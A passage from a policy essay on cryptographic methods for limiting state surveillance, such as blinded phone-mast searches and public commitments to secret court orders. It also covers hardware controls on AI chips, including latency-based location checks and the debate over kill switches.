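The state could also apply these techniques to its own searches. Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher, suggested in 2017 that police might send an encrypted detection program to people's devices. The program would examine their data there, and the police would receive only the result. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, has argued more generally that AI and cryptography could let institutions learn what they need to know without seeing everything else. Both have compared this to using a sniffer dog, and the European commissioner Ylva Johansson made the same comparison for message scanning.

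A 2010 case shows why this is attractive. The FBI was looking for two men who had robbed a series of banks in Arizona and Colorado. It obtained more than 150,000 phone numbers from the records of phone masts near several of the banks, and looked for a number that appeared in more than one place. The search worked, but it also gave the FBI the approximate locations of thousands of innocent people.

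In 2014 three computer scientists, Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum, described a way to make the same search without exposing those people. Suppose a court's secret number is 4 and the FBI's is 5. Each multiplies every phone number on the phone company's lists by its secret number, so the phone number 6 becomes 120 on every list where it appears. The FBI looks for values that occur on several lists and finds 120. The court and the FBI then each divide by their own secret number to recover the 6, and they never unscramble the rest. The real system, like Apple's scanner, uses a calculation that outsiders cannot undo by simple division.

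For this kind of search, the method escapes most of the objections to key escrow:

| Objection to key escrow | Does it apply to the phone-mast search? |
|---|---|
| Users' old messages become readable | No, because it uses records the phone company already keeps |
| A thief could steal the keys | Partly, but the thief would also need the scrambled lists |
| The government controls both halves of the key | Not if a court holds one, whereas both of Clipper's agents were in the executive branch |
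| Other countries will demand the same power | Yes, though they can already demand the full records |

It does not settle which questions the police may ask. The same calculation would find everyone who had attended three opposition rallies, and the scrambling would protect only the people who had not attended all three. A court that holds one of the secrets can refuse such a search, but a court under the government's control would not. Innocent people can also match, such as a delivery driver who happened to pass all three banks on the days of the robberies.

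Trask's proposal is harder to defend because it is client-side scanning, a search of private data on people's own devices. Encrypting the detector would stop criminals from studying it to evade it, but it would worsen an existing problem with such scanning by preventing everyone else from finding out what the detector looks for. The comparison to a sniffer dog holds only if the handler cannot secretly retrain the dog to find leaflets. False alarms would also remain a problem when the crime is rare.

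These methods are best suited to data the state can already obtain in readable form. Using them, an agency that now receives 150,000 phone numbers would receive one or two, with little loss to the investigation. The methods are a poor reason to let the state search data it cannot reach today.

Cryptography can also let the public count secret searches. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues at MIT proposed that courts publish a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, as soon as a judge approves a secret surveillance order. The public can count the envelopes without reading the orders inside. When the court later unseals an order, anyone can check that nobody has altered it. Clipper's detailed audit records stayed with the government. A public log of this kind would have let outsiders see how often officials asked for keys, though not whether each request was justified.

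### Controls built into AI chips

Chips are physical, so controlling them avoids the difficulty that Vermeer found in controlling software. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved many of them through other countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location.

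One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip can seem closer only if someone extracts its key and uses it elsewhere.

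Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, attacked proposals for hardware controls in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, likened backdoors and remote "kill switches", which can disable a chip from afar, to the Clipper chip. He argued that they would give hackers a weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since Chinese officials had summoned it a few days earlier to answer questions about supposed backdoors in a chip it sold in China.

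Supporters of location checks reply that the comparison is unfair because the check does not read anyone's data. It gives the verifier only a chip's rough location, and someone who stole the verifier's keys would not learn what the chip was processing. The reply is convincing for a simple location check. Later in 2025, Nvidia itself developed optional software that could help customers verify where their chips were.

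Reber's comparison becomes more apt as the controls do more:

| What the control does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reports roughly where the chip is | Someone learns the location of a data centre |
| Lets an outsider switch the chip off | A hacker or a hostile government could shut down a hospital's computers |
| Reports what kind of program is running | The report could reveal a company's secrets or be expanded to include users' data |

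Foreign customers who rejected encryption that the US government could open may also reject chips that it can locate, even if the location check is harmless. A published design that outsiders can test would help, whereas the government kept the Clipper chip's cipher secret for five years.

Even a perfect location check would do little to limit surveillance. In the earlier example, a model read everything 100 million people wrote in a day, about 167 billion tokens, or 1.9 million a second. If we roughly assume that one modern chip running a small model can read 10,000 tokens a second, the job needs about 200 chips. A government could smuggle that many, use older ones, or rent them in a country where they are legal, and the rented chips would pass the location check. Export controls may slow a rival's most advanced AI research, which can use many thousands of chips at once, far more than a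 secret police force needs.
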